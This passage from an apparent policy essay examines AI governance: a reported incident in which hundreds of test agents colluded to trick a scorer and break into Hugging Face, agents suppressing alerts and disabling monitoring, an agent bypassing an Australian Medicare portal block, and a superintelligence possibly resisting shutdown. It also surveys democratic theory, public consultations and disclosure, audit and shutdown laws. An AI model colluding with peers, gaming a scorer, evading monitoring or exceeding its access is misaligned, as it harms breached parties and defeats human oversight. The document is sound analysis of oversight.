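
But the intruders had already reached internal data and login credentials. The defenders were also lucky that most of the attacking agents stopped running about a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. The investigators who later studied the agents think an outside process probably shut them down. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers after a breach, but detecting an attack with a biological virus after it has happened might be too late.

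### When the guards work together

Rival AIs can check one another only if they don't collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. Collusion may not require a secret agreement, or even any messages. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and others in which AI agents divided markets among themselves.

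The AI agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together far more openly. The attack began during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, where many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, most of them looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

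Many agents helped others they called "peers" when doing so did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to gather information for the others. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Restraint was possible, since the investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a non-public dataset to ask for access, because it thought the message would probably be unwelcome or manipulative. None of the agents alerted a human, though a handful considered it.

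That result is bad for anyone who hopes to use AIs as guards. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. Copies with the same inclinations don't provide independent checks, because if one is willing to break the rules for its peers, most of the others probably are too.

It is less clear what AIs from different companies would do. Their owners compete, and could reward an AI for exposing a rival's misconduct. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain some of the behaviour. But companies use similar methods and data, so their AIs may share blind spots. GLM-5.2 helped investigate agents from another company, but it was analysing records of the attack, so the attackers had no chance to offer it a deal.

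In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that a group of agents could hide inside an AI company and recruit newer, more capable models as they arrive. This is a forecast, and the agents in the July attack made little effort to deceive people. But if she is right, rivalry between companies would offer little protection once such a group controlled one company's security and research.

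### Losing influence without losing a war

People could also lose control even if the AIs keep one another in check. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, people's votes and spending may have less influence. This could happen without any AI planning it or seizing power, and each step may look sensible to the firm or ministry that takes it.

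Competition between AIs stops any one of them from ruling alone, but it doesn't prevent all of them from drifting away from what people want, and it could speed up that drift. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that lets its AI decide, and an AI that puts some of its effort into helping people may grow more slowly than one that puts everything into growth.

People may also lose the ability to object. Trivedi and colleagues describe junior radiologists who learn their trade from AI annotations while senior ones lose skills they no longer practise. The doctors approve the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their approval. A doctor still formally makes the decision, but fewer and fewer doctors could spot a mistake. Trivedi and colleagues favour tools that offer people options over tools that replace their judgment, and propose measuring the effect on human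 skills when testing an AI.

Defenders of a world with many competing AIs can reply that people will own the AIs and share in the wealth they create, and that a slow change leaves more time to respond than a sudden takeover. Both replies depend on governments continuing to protect ordinary owners and listen to voters, even when governments no longer need these people's labour.

### What a balance needs from outside

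In Turchin and colleagues' scheme, the AIs must be numerous, benefit from cooperation, have varied goals, and have some way to settle conflicts peacefully. They leave open whether this arrangement would be stable, or would end in war between the AIs or dictatorship by one of them.

A balance among competing AIs therefore needs rules about what they may do to one another and to people, and a reliable way to identify the owner of an AI that breaks them. Even the agents in the July incident developed conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing plans, but these sometimes broke down into conflict. Rules made by the AIs could also benefit only the AIs, as a price-fixing agreement benefits only the sellers.

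Enforcement is harder, because whoever polices the network must be able to stop its strongest member, and so could threaten everyone else. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a network able to reach unanimous decisions would in effect be a singleton, and might develop into an AI Nanny made of many parts. If nobody outside the network could overrule it, people would be ruled by a group of AIs instead of a single one. To keep the final say, people would need courts and regulators that can restrain the owners of AI, and a way to settle disputes between AIs that answer to different states.

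## What would democratic control add, and can the public exercise it?

Courts and regulators can restrain the owners of AI on the public's behalf only if the public controls the courts and regulators. Some people defend public control because they think it leads to better decisions. Others say that people are owed a say over whoever governs them, even if somebody else would decide better. An AI that governed brilliantly would seriously challenge the first argument but would not affect the second.

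### Better decisions and the right to a say

The first argument that democratic control produces better results concerns information. The people whom a policy hurts usually notice before the officials who wrote it, and journalists and opposition parties have reasons to publicise the complaint. Knowledge of how a rule works in practice is also scattered among millions of people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group whose members think in different ways can outperform individual experts, however able they are. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that she assumes everyone involved has broadly the same kind of mind. A group that outperforms human experts may still do worse than a superintelligence.

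Voters can also remove a bad ruler, which helps even if they can't predict who will govern well. Suppose half of all candidates would govern badly, and voters pick the first ruler at random. After each term, they judge the ruler correctly four times out of five. They keep a ruler they think is good and replace one they think is bad with another random candidate. Over the long run, bad rulers will hold office 20% of the time. If nobody could remove the first ruler, there would be a 50% chance that a bad ruler held office permanently.

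In this simple case, the share of time under bad rulers equals the share of wrong judgments. Voters who judge no better than a coin toss therefore gain nothing from elections. An AI that cannot be removed but has a 95% chance of being good would do better on average than voters who are right 80% of the time, though a bad one would stay in power. So the argument from results depends heavily on whether people can tell how well they are governed.

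The argument from what people are owed applies even if the ruler makes no mistakes. The philosopher David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the error of thinking that someone who knows better may therefore give orders. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it by force. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Philip Pettit, who writes in the republican tradition, argues that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. By that standard, people ruled by a superintelligence they could not control would be unfree even if it were kind, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree.

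### Why a capability gap weakens every check

Rost uses these theories to ask whether a superintelligence could ever govern legitimately. He considers an AI with a constitutional mandate for one field, such as checking whether states keep a treaty, rather than an easier target like an AI dictator. National and local governments keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. The guardian AIs that Goertzel and others proposed would have far more power and far fewer limits.

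Rost sets six tests and treats each as necessary.

| Test | What people need to be able to do | The difficulty with a far more capable ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the reasons for its decisions | They may be unable to follow the reasons even with full access to them |
| Accountability | See what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties | They cannot evaluate the explanations, and it may evade the penalties |
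| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it wanted to |
| Non-domination | Contest and control its power over them | It can interfere at will, even if it never does |
| Subsidiarity | Keep decisions at the lowest level that can handle them | It outperforms the lower levels at almost everything |
| Resilience | Carry on if the institution fails | Everyone depends on one system |

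Existing institutions pass these tests unevenly, and Rost examines them to learn what makes passing possible. His best example is a central bank. Few citizens can follow its reasoning, but it publishes minutes, its governors testify before the legislature, and politicians can appoint a replacement when a governor's term ends. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Each relies on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, with help from their own economists.

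Rost calls the underlying condition "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and the people they govern. Political theorists have rarely had to mention it because it has always held. If it disappears, people can no longer assess the ruler's reasons, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions. Losing these checks together matters because checks protect people better when they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in ten, all three will miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases. If they all fail for the same reason, they can all miss it as often as once in ten.

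Whether this problem can be solved depends on why people cannot follow the ruler's reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. Judges couldn't inspect the program because its developer claimed it was a trade secret. Disclosure would solve that kind of problem, and better tools for examining AI systems might solve similar ones. Rost is concerned with reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it.

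People could instead judge the ruler by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They do not need to understand how it makes decisions, as long as they can assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI. But a superintelligence would change the world so much that people might not know how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it.

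A superintelligence might also refuse to be shut down. In 458 BC, the Romans gave Cincinnatus the emergency powers of a dictator for up to six months. He resigned after 16 days, after dealing with the military crisis. Rost notes that the people around Cincinnatus expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he refused. A superintelligence might accept limits because it shares the value of accepting them, or because its design makes resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to guarantee either at that level of ability. Rost leaves open that it might also conclude that it should accept human control to keep people's trust.

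Even an obedient AI might end up governing everything, through steps that could each be democratic. If it does well in its first field, legislatures have good reason to give it a second. A pandemic or financial crash may lead it to exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it helped. The boundaries between fields are also vague. Limits on what an institution may govern are hard to enforce even when humans run it. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a proposed law exceeded the Union's proper role. The European Commission was not obliged to withdraw the proposal. It did so, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

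Rost concludes that four of the six failures are structural, meaning they follow from the capability gap however the AI is designed. Better institutions might address two of the six, the growing mandate and the dependence on one system. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory. Addressing the remaining two, accountability and corrigibility, depends more on technical progress.

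The tests come largely from democratic theory, so a ruler outside democracy may seem bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions, including unelected ones, get varied results on his tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes. His better answer is that such a person still needs somebody other than the ruler to check the outcomes and decide whether the measures capture what people value.

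He also claims, less convincingly, that an AI confined to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that justified giving it power. People can often check a solution they could never have found, such as a long mathematical proof, so an AI that had to supply checkable reasons might keep much of its advantage. But many political decisions can't be verified step by step, such as whether a treaty will hold for 50 years or whether a risk is worth taking. Other AIs could help people with such judgments, but only if they did not collude with the ruler, and the behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gives reason to worry that they would.

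### Power that other powers can stop

Republican theory offers a way to restrain a ruler without first ensuring that the ruler is good. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied it to superintelligence in a 2024 essay for *Isonomia Quarterly*. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Deudney and Singh connect the technical problem of controlling such a system to the much older problem of how a public can protect itself from any power strong enough to oppress it.

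Deudney had developed the theory in his book *Bounding Power*, and Inoguchi's (2008) review of the book placed it within a revival of classical political thought. According to the theory, people are in danger both from anarchy, where nobody can stop violence, and from hierarchy, where nobody can stop the ruler. A strong government ends anarchy by creating hierarchy. Republics seek an order in between, which Deudney calls "negarchy", where the holders of power restrain one another.

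Ancient Rome is the standard example. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andy Hall cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman constitution was stable because consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. Anyone who tried to seize control could expect the others to resist, which discouraged abuse of power without requiring the Romans to be especially virtuous.

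Even a superintelligence that obeyed every command would upset the constitutional division of powers. Suppose the head of a government AI project decides to seize power. The legislature can order him to hand over the system and the president can send soldiers to the data centre, but neither can make him obey if his AI can defeat the soldiers. The constitution would still divide powers on paper, but in practice that division would depend on one official's goodwill. The same would be true in a democracy and in a dictatorship, so a democratic country winning the race to superintelligence would not be enough to prevent this.

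On the republican view, the restraints must therefore exist before anyone has a system that powerful, and they must cover the people who command it as well as the machine. One body might build AI systems, another might decide whether a new system may be trained, and a third might keep the means to switch it off. No official could then use the whole apparatus alone. Each body also needs enough independent expertise and physical control to make its refusal effective.

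The theory's obvious weakness is that it grew out of experience with human rulers, and consuls had roughly the same abilities as senators. A superintelligence might persuade or deceive all three bodies at once. Divided powers therefore look most promising against human usurpers and against AI systems that people can still switch off. For systems that people couldn't switch off, republican principles suggest not building them until somebody knows how to restrain them.

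Others object that dividing power would put a democracy at a disadvantage in a race. Allison Stanger, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), argues that competition with China is instead a reason to keep power divided. In her view, the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because concentrating power does an authoritarian state no harm at home, while China's rulers cannot copy a plural society without losing control. She does not want developers to release everything, since nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to help make a pathogen. Her argument is a good reason for a democracy to stay plural in a long contest, but it is weaker for a short race, which a centralised state might win before the drawbacks of central control appeared.

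### Ignorant voters and absent subjects

A public that controls AI may use its control badly. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that most voters know so little about politics that restricting their participation would be justified. The usual mathematical argument for majority rule can also count against it. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. With 1,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 0.1% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. A widely shared misconception about AI could push the public's accuracy below 50%.

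Short-sightedness is especially worrying when a catastrophe has not happened yet. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Politicians who respond to such incentives would spend too little on AI safety until after the first disaster.

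Defenders of democracy can accept all this and still doubt the alternative. Voters don't have to settle technical questions. They can choose goals and dismiss governments, while experts advise and constitutions protect minorities from hasty majorities. AI may also make the public more competent. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall sketches how people could use AI to govern themselves better. But a system that explains politics to millions of voters can also steer them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. Voters would need to choose among AI advisers with different owners, and somebody would have to check the advice.

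Democratic control is harder to defend on behalf of those who have no vote. Future generations and animals cannot vote on today's AI policy, and neither can AI systems, which might turn out to have experiences of their own. Foreigners cannot vote in the country that builds the most powerful AI, and its voters may be willing to accept risks that fall on others. A benevolent AI could weigh all these interests without having to win an election. Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI, and God* (2025) lends this view some support by arguing that living under a dominant but friendly AI might not be so bad.

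The problem is where the AI would get its benevolent values. If its builders decide how much animals count, a few people impose their view on everyone. If it follows the idealised wishes of humankind, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, animals count only as much as people would want them to. Some hope that a superintelligence would discover the right values itself, but Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI might recognise the right values without acting on them.

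Democracies can help those who have no vote. They have extended the vote to people they once excluded, and Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations. An AI that understands animals unusually well could advise a parliament, which respects Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. But none of this guarantees that the majority will listen. If people go on ignoring animals for centuries, an argument about what voters are owed does not help the animals. The best reply on the animals' behalf is that they could not correct a mistaken guardian either, whereas human majorities have sometimes changed their minds.

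### What happened when organisers asked the public

Whether ordinary people can make useful decisions about AI is partly an empirical question. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organizers sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on them.

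The organisers then combined the votes into a single list, favouring statements that appealed across groups with different opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in one group and 30% of the other scores only 0.30. This prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one on everything, but it also tends to leave out the most divisive questions.

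Anthropic trained a model on the resulting list with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Its paper *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that roughly half of the ideas in the public's rules and the company's own overlapped, and that the public put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

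*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with public input showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well on tests of ability. So public input need not make a model worse. But the participants mostly voted on one another's statements without discussing them, the organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or technically impossible, and nobody asked whether Anthropic should build more powerful AI at all.

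A year later, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people who disagree, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings to choose a statement, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it.

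More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, including a representative sample in a virtual citizens' assembly. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The revised statements gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group.

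These results suggest that AI could make serious discussion practical for far larger groups, but they don't show that the groups reached better decisions. The system did not check facts, so members could agree on something false, and a 56% preference is only a modest lead. It is also somewhat awkward to ask people to control AI companies through a mediator that an AI company built, so an independent body would have to be able to test the mediator for bias.

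Later exercises have reached more people and dealt more directly with AI products. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank AI responses to contentious requests, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. That year, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants read briefing material and questioned experts before giving their final opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, repeated online consultations about AI with people around the world.

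| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who took part | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained an experimental model on it |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Google DeepMind researchers | More than 5,000 people in the UK | Researchers published it |
| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | OpenAI | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or declined others |
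| Stanford's forum, 2025 | Stanford researchers with technology companies | People in the United States and India | Companies received it as advice |
| Global Dialogues, from 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project | People in dozens of countries | Organisers published it for others to use |

None of these results were binding, but they could still have an effect. Anthropic, for example, added a principle on disability rights from the 2023 exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models, though it chose which principle to take and was free to ignore it. Participants also answered questions that somebody else had picked, so a company can sincerely consult the public about a chatbot's manners while deciding alone how fast to develop superintelligence.

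Opinion surveys reach more people but require less of them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%, while 48% placed cures for diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. A government can learn from such figures what worries people, but not how much delay to a cancer cure they would accept for a safer AI, because people need information and some time to think before they can answer that.

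Governments have sometimes connected deliberation to a real decision. In Ireland, parliament asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly recommended change, a parliamentary committee studied its proposals, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban in a 2018 referendum. The assembly could not change the law itself, but its proposals had a recognised path to a binding vote. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government rejected or weakened several of them.

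Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council through which the public would help govern AI. It argues that representative government arose when large-scale deliberation was impossible, and that technology has since removed much of that obstacle. It acknowledges that the details may contain fatal flaws. One detail is whether the council could choose its own questions and get answers from reluctant companies. Without that power, it would be another consultation, and even with it, members would need someone able to verify the companies' answers.

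## How can a democracy oversee those who build and command advanced AI?

Oversight of advanced AI takes several steps that depend on one another. Someone has to tell the authorities what an AI system did, and an outsider with a legal right to look inside the company has to test whether that account is true. An official has to be able to stop the system, a court has to be able to punish those responsible, and legislators and judges have to keep watch on the officials. One missing step can make the rest useless. A regulator will not shut down a system over an incident it has never heard of, and verifying a company's answers is wasted effort if nobody can act on the findings.

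Most of the new laws deal with companies. But governments command advanced AI too, and a president who misuses it may be better able than any company to obstruct an investigation.

### What companies must disclose

California, home to several of the largest AI companies, passed SB 53 in 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills 50 or more people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to an analysis by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

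The law sets a high bar for what counts as an incident, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An agent that breaks into a website without hurting anyone may not meet it. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to extend the duty to losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). AI companies have often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over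 AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Companies that must report incidents therefore also need to be required to look for them, because otherwise the company that monitors its agents least will have the fewest incidents to report.

### Independent testing

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state by 2029. Auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks.

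Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. A developer that hires one may benefit in court, because SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft that offered companies much more protection. Under that draft, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Private certifiers would then have been selling legal protection, and developers would have had an incentive to look for the most lenient one.

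Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits, but only from 2028. The European Union's AI Act gives oversight to a public authority, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and to test the models itself or appoint experts to test them.

An audit's value depends heavily on the standard the auditor uses. Checking that a company follows its own safety plan is much easier than judging whether the plan is good enough, but a company that promises little will pass the easier check. California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended in November 2026 that the state set minimum standards for every developer and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's announcement,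 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents these as proposals, and the legislature has not yet enacted them.

### The power to stop a model

The European Commission can order a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. This is the strongest power to stop a model among the rules now in force, but it was designed for products, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved internal models.

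California's November proposals would cover this earlier stage. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research and prove that they can shut their models down. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement.

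A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that could delay increases in an AI system's capabilities and issue emergency orders, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office in *All Initiatives*. Officials might be more willing to order a delay than a shutdown when evidence is incomplete, because a delay is less drastic.

A shutdown order works only on computers that somebody controls. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and an agent that has copied itself onto other machines may keep running after its developer switches off the original. A governor could also abuse the power by threatening to shut down a company for political reasons, or by sparing one that supports him. If orders lapsed within days unless a judge confirmed them, an official could act in an emergency without gaining permanent power over the industry.

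### Punishment after the event

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

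The 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count, not 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims yet. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each incident once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But the court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants it to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes in how the company works, which could cost far more than the fines.

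Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Even a fine that large has limits as a deterrent, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Penalties therefore have to apply to careless testing and late reports, well before anyone is hurt.

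### Promises without a law behind them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the results.

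The Accord gives outside auditors a formal role, and a director who has received an auditor's warning cannot easily claim ignorance later. But it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors report alarming findings to the company that pays them. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

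Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more promising commitment to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and could see a model during training, unlike an auditor who arrives before a product launch. The arrangement's value depends on its terms, because an evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who is not allowed to speak to regulators, is closer to a consultant than an inspector. Newsom asked in his September order for advice on making such access compulsory, according to Random Lengths News in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

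A company can easily withdraw a promise, as Anthropic has shown. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A sensible argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But people would most need the pledge in a close race. A law could bind the competitors too, at least within its territory.

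### What each rule can compel

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | What it can compel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce rules for general-purpose models since 2 August | Documents, official tests, changes to a model, withdrawal from the market, fines | May not reach purely internal models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans and incident reports | Narrow definition of an incident; no outside audit |
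| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September; registration compulsory from 2029 | Registration and independence of auditors | Developers need not hire an auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty starts in 2028 | Yearly independent audits | No compulsory audit before then |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not yet in effect |
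| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September | Nothing | Companies choose their auditors and can walk away |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | Outside tests, reports within 48 hours, emergency shutdown, caps on self-improving AI, if enacted | Need legislation |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Pending | Safety plans, incident reports and outside review, if enacted | Would displace state safety laws |

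The American rules mostly require paperwork and do little to stop anything. California's proposals would change that, but the FRONTIER Act might not. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of the act's sponsors expects it to bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

### The Medicare breach, day by day

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an internal agent by asking it to research medical spending. The agent went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files.

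The damage was small. OpenAI said that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian government was more worried about the delay. Emails and text messages published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* provide a timeline of the case.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 18 June |
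|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
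| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 93 |

The failure was in disclosure. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, then another 29 days to tell the Australians. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia's staff needed only about four days to confirm the weakness after they saw the email. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and followed it with details.

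None of the rules in force would clearly have helped. SB 53's 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have brought the report forward to 27 August and cut the delay from 84 days to 70. But the breach injured nobody and probably did not count as a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut the delay to 58 days if it had been in effect and had covered the breach. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but those reports go to European authorities. The incident may also have been too minor, and the model too private, for the EU duty to apply. The Accord came too late and contains no duty to tell a foreign victim. California's laws on auditors do not require incident reports.

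California's proposed 48-hour limit would have made the biggest difference, because the state also wants to cover losses of control. It would have moved the report to 14 August, 57 days after the breach. But the report would have gone to officials in California, who would have had to pass it on to Canberra. A duty to tell the victim directly would be simpler.

The first 55 days are harder to shorten. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than any team of inspectors could read. A yearly audit might have come months too late. An embedded evaluator could have caught the breach earlier, but only with access to the records and with software good enough to search them.

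The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. No official had thought to tell the AI Safety Institute until a member of the minister's staff asked about it by text message. The staffer asked partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Every government that expects such warnings needs to give every large developer a single address that staff monitor around the clock.

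Officials also had reasons to keep quiet. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. This became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages in parliament on 23 November. A taskforce was set up to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, which may be hard to prove if no human intended the break-in. The government has said it will introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

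### When the people in command are the danger

A government could do things with advanced AI that no company could, yet almost none of the rules in the table restrain governments. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws deal with developers.

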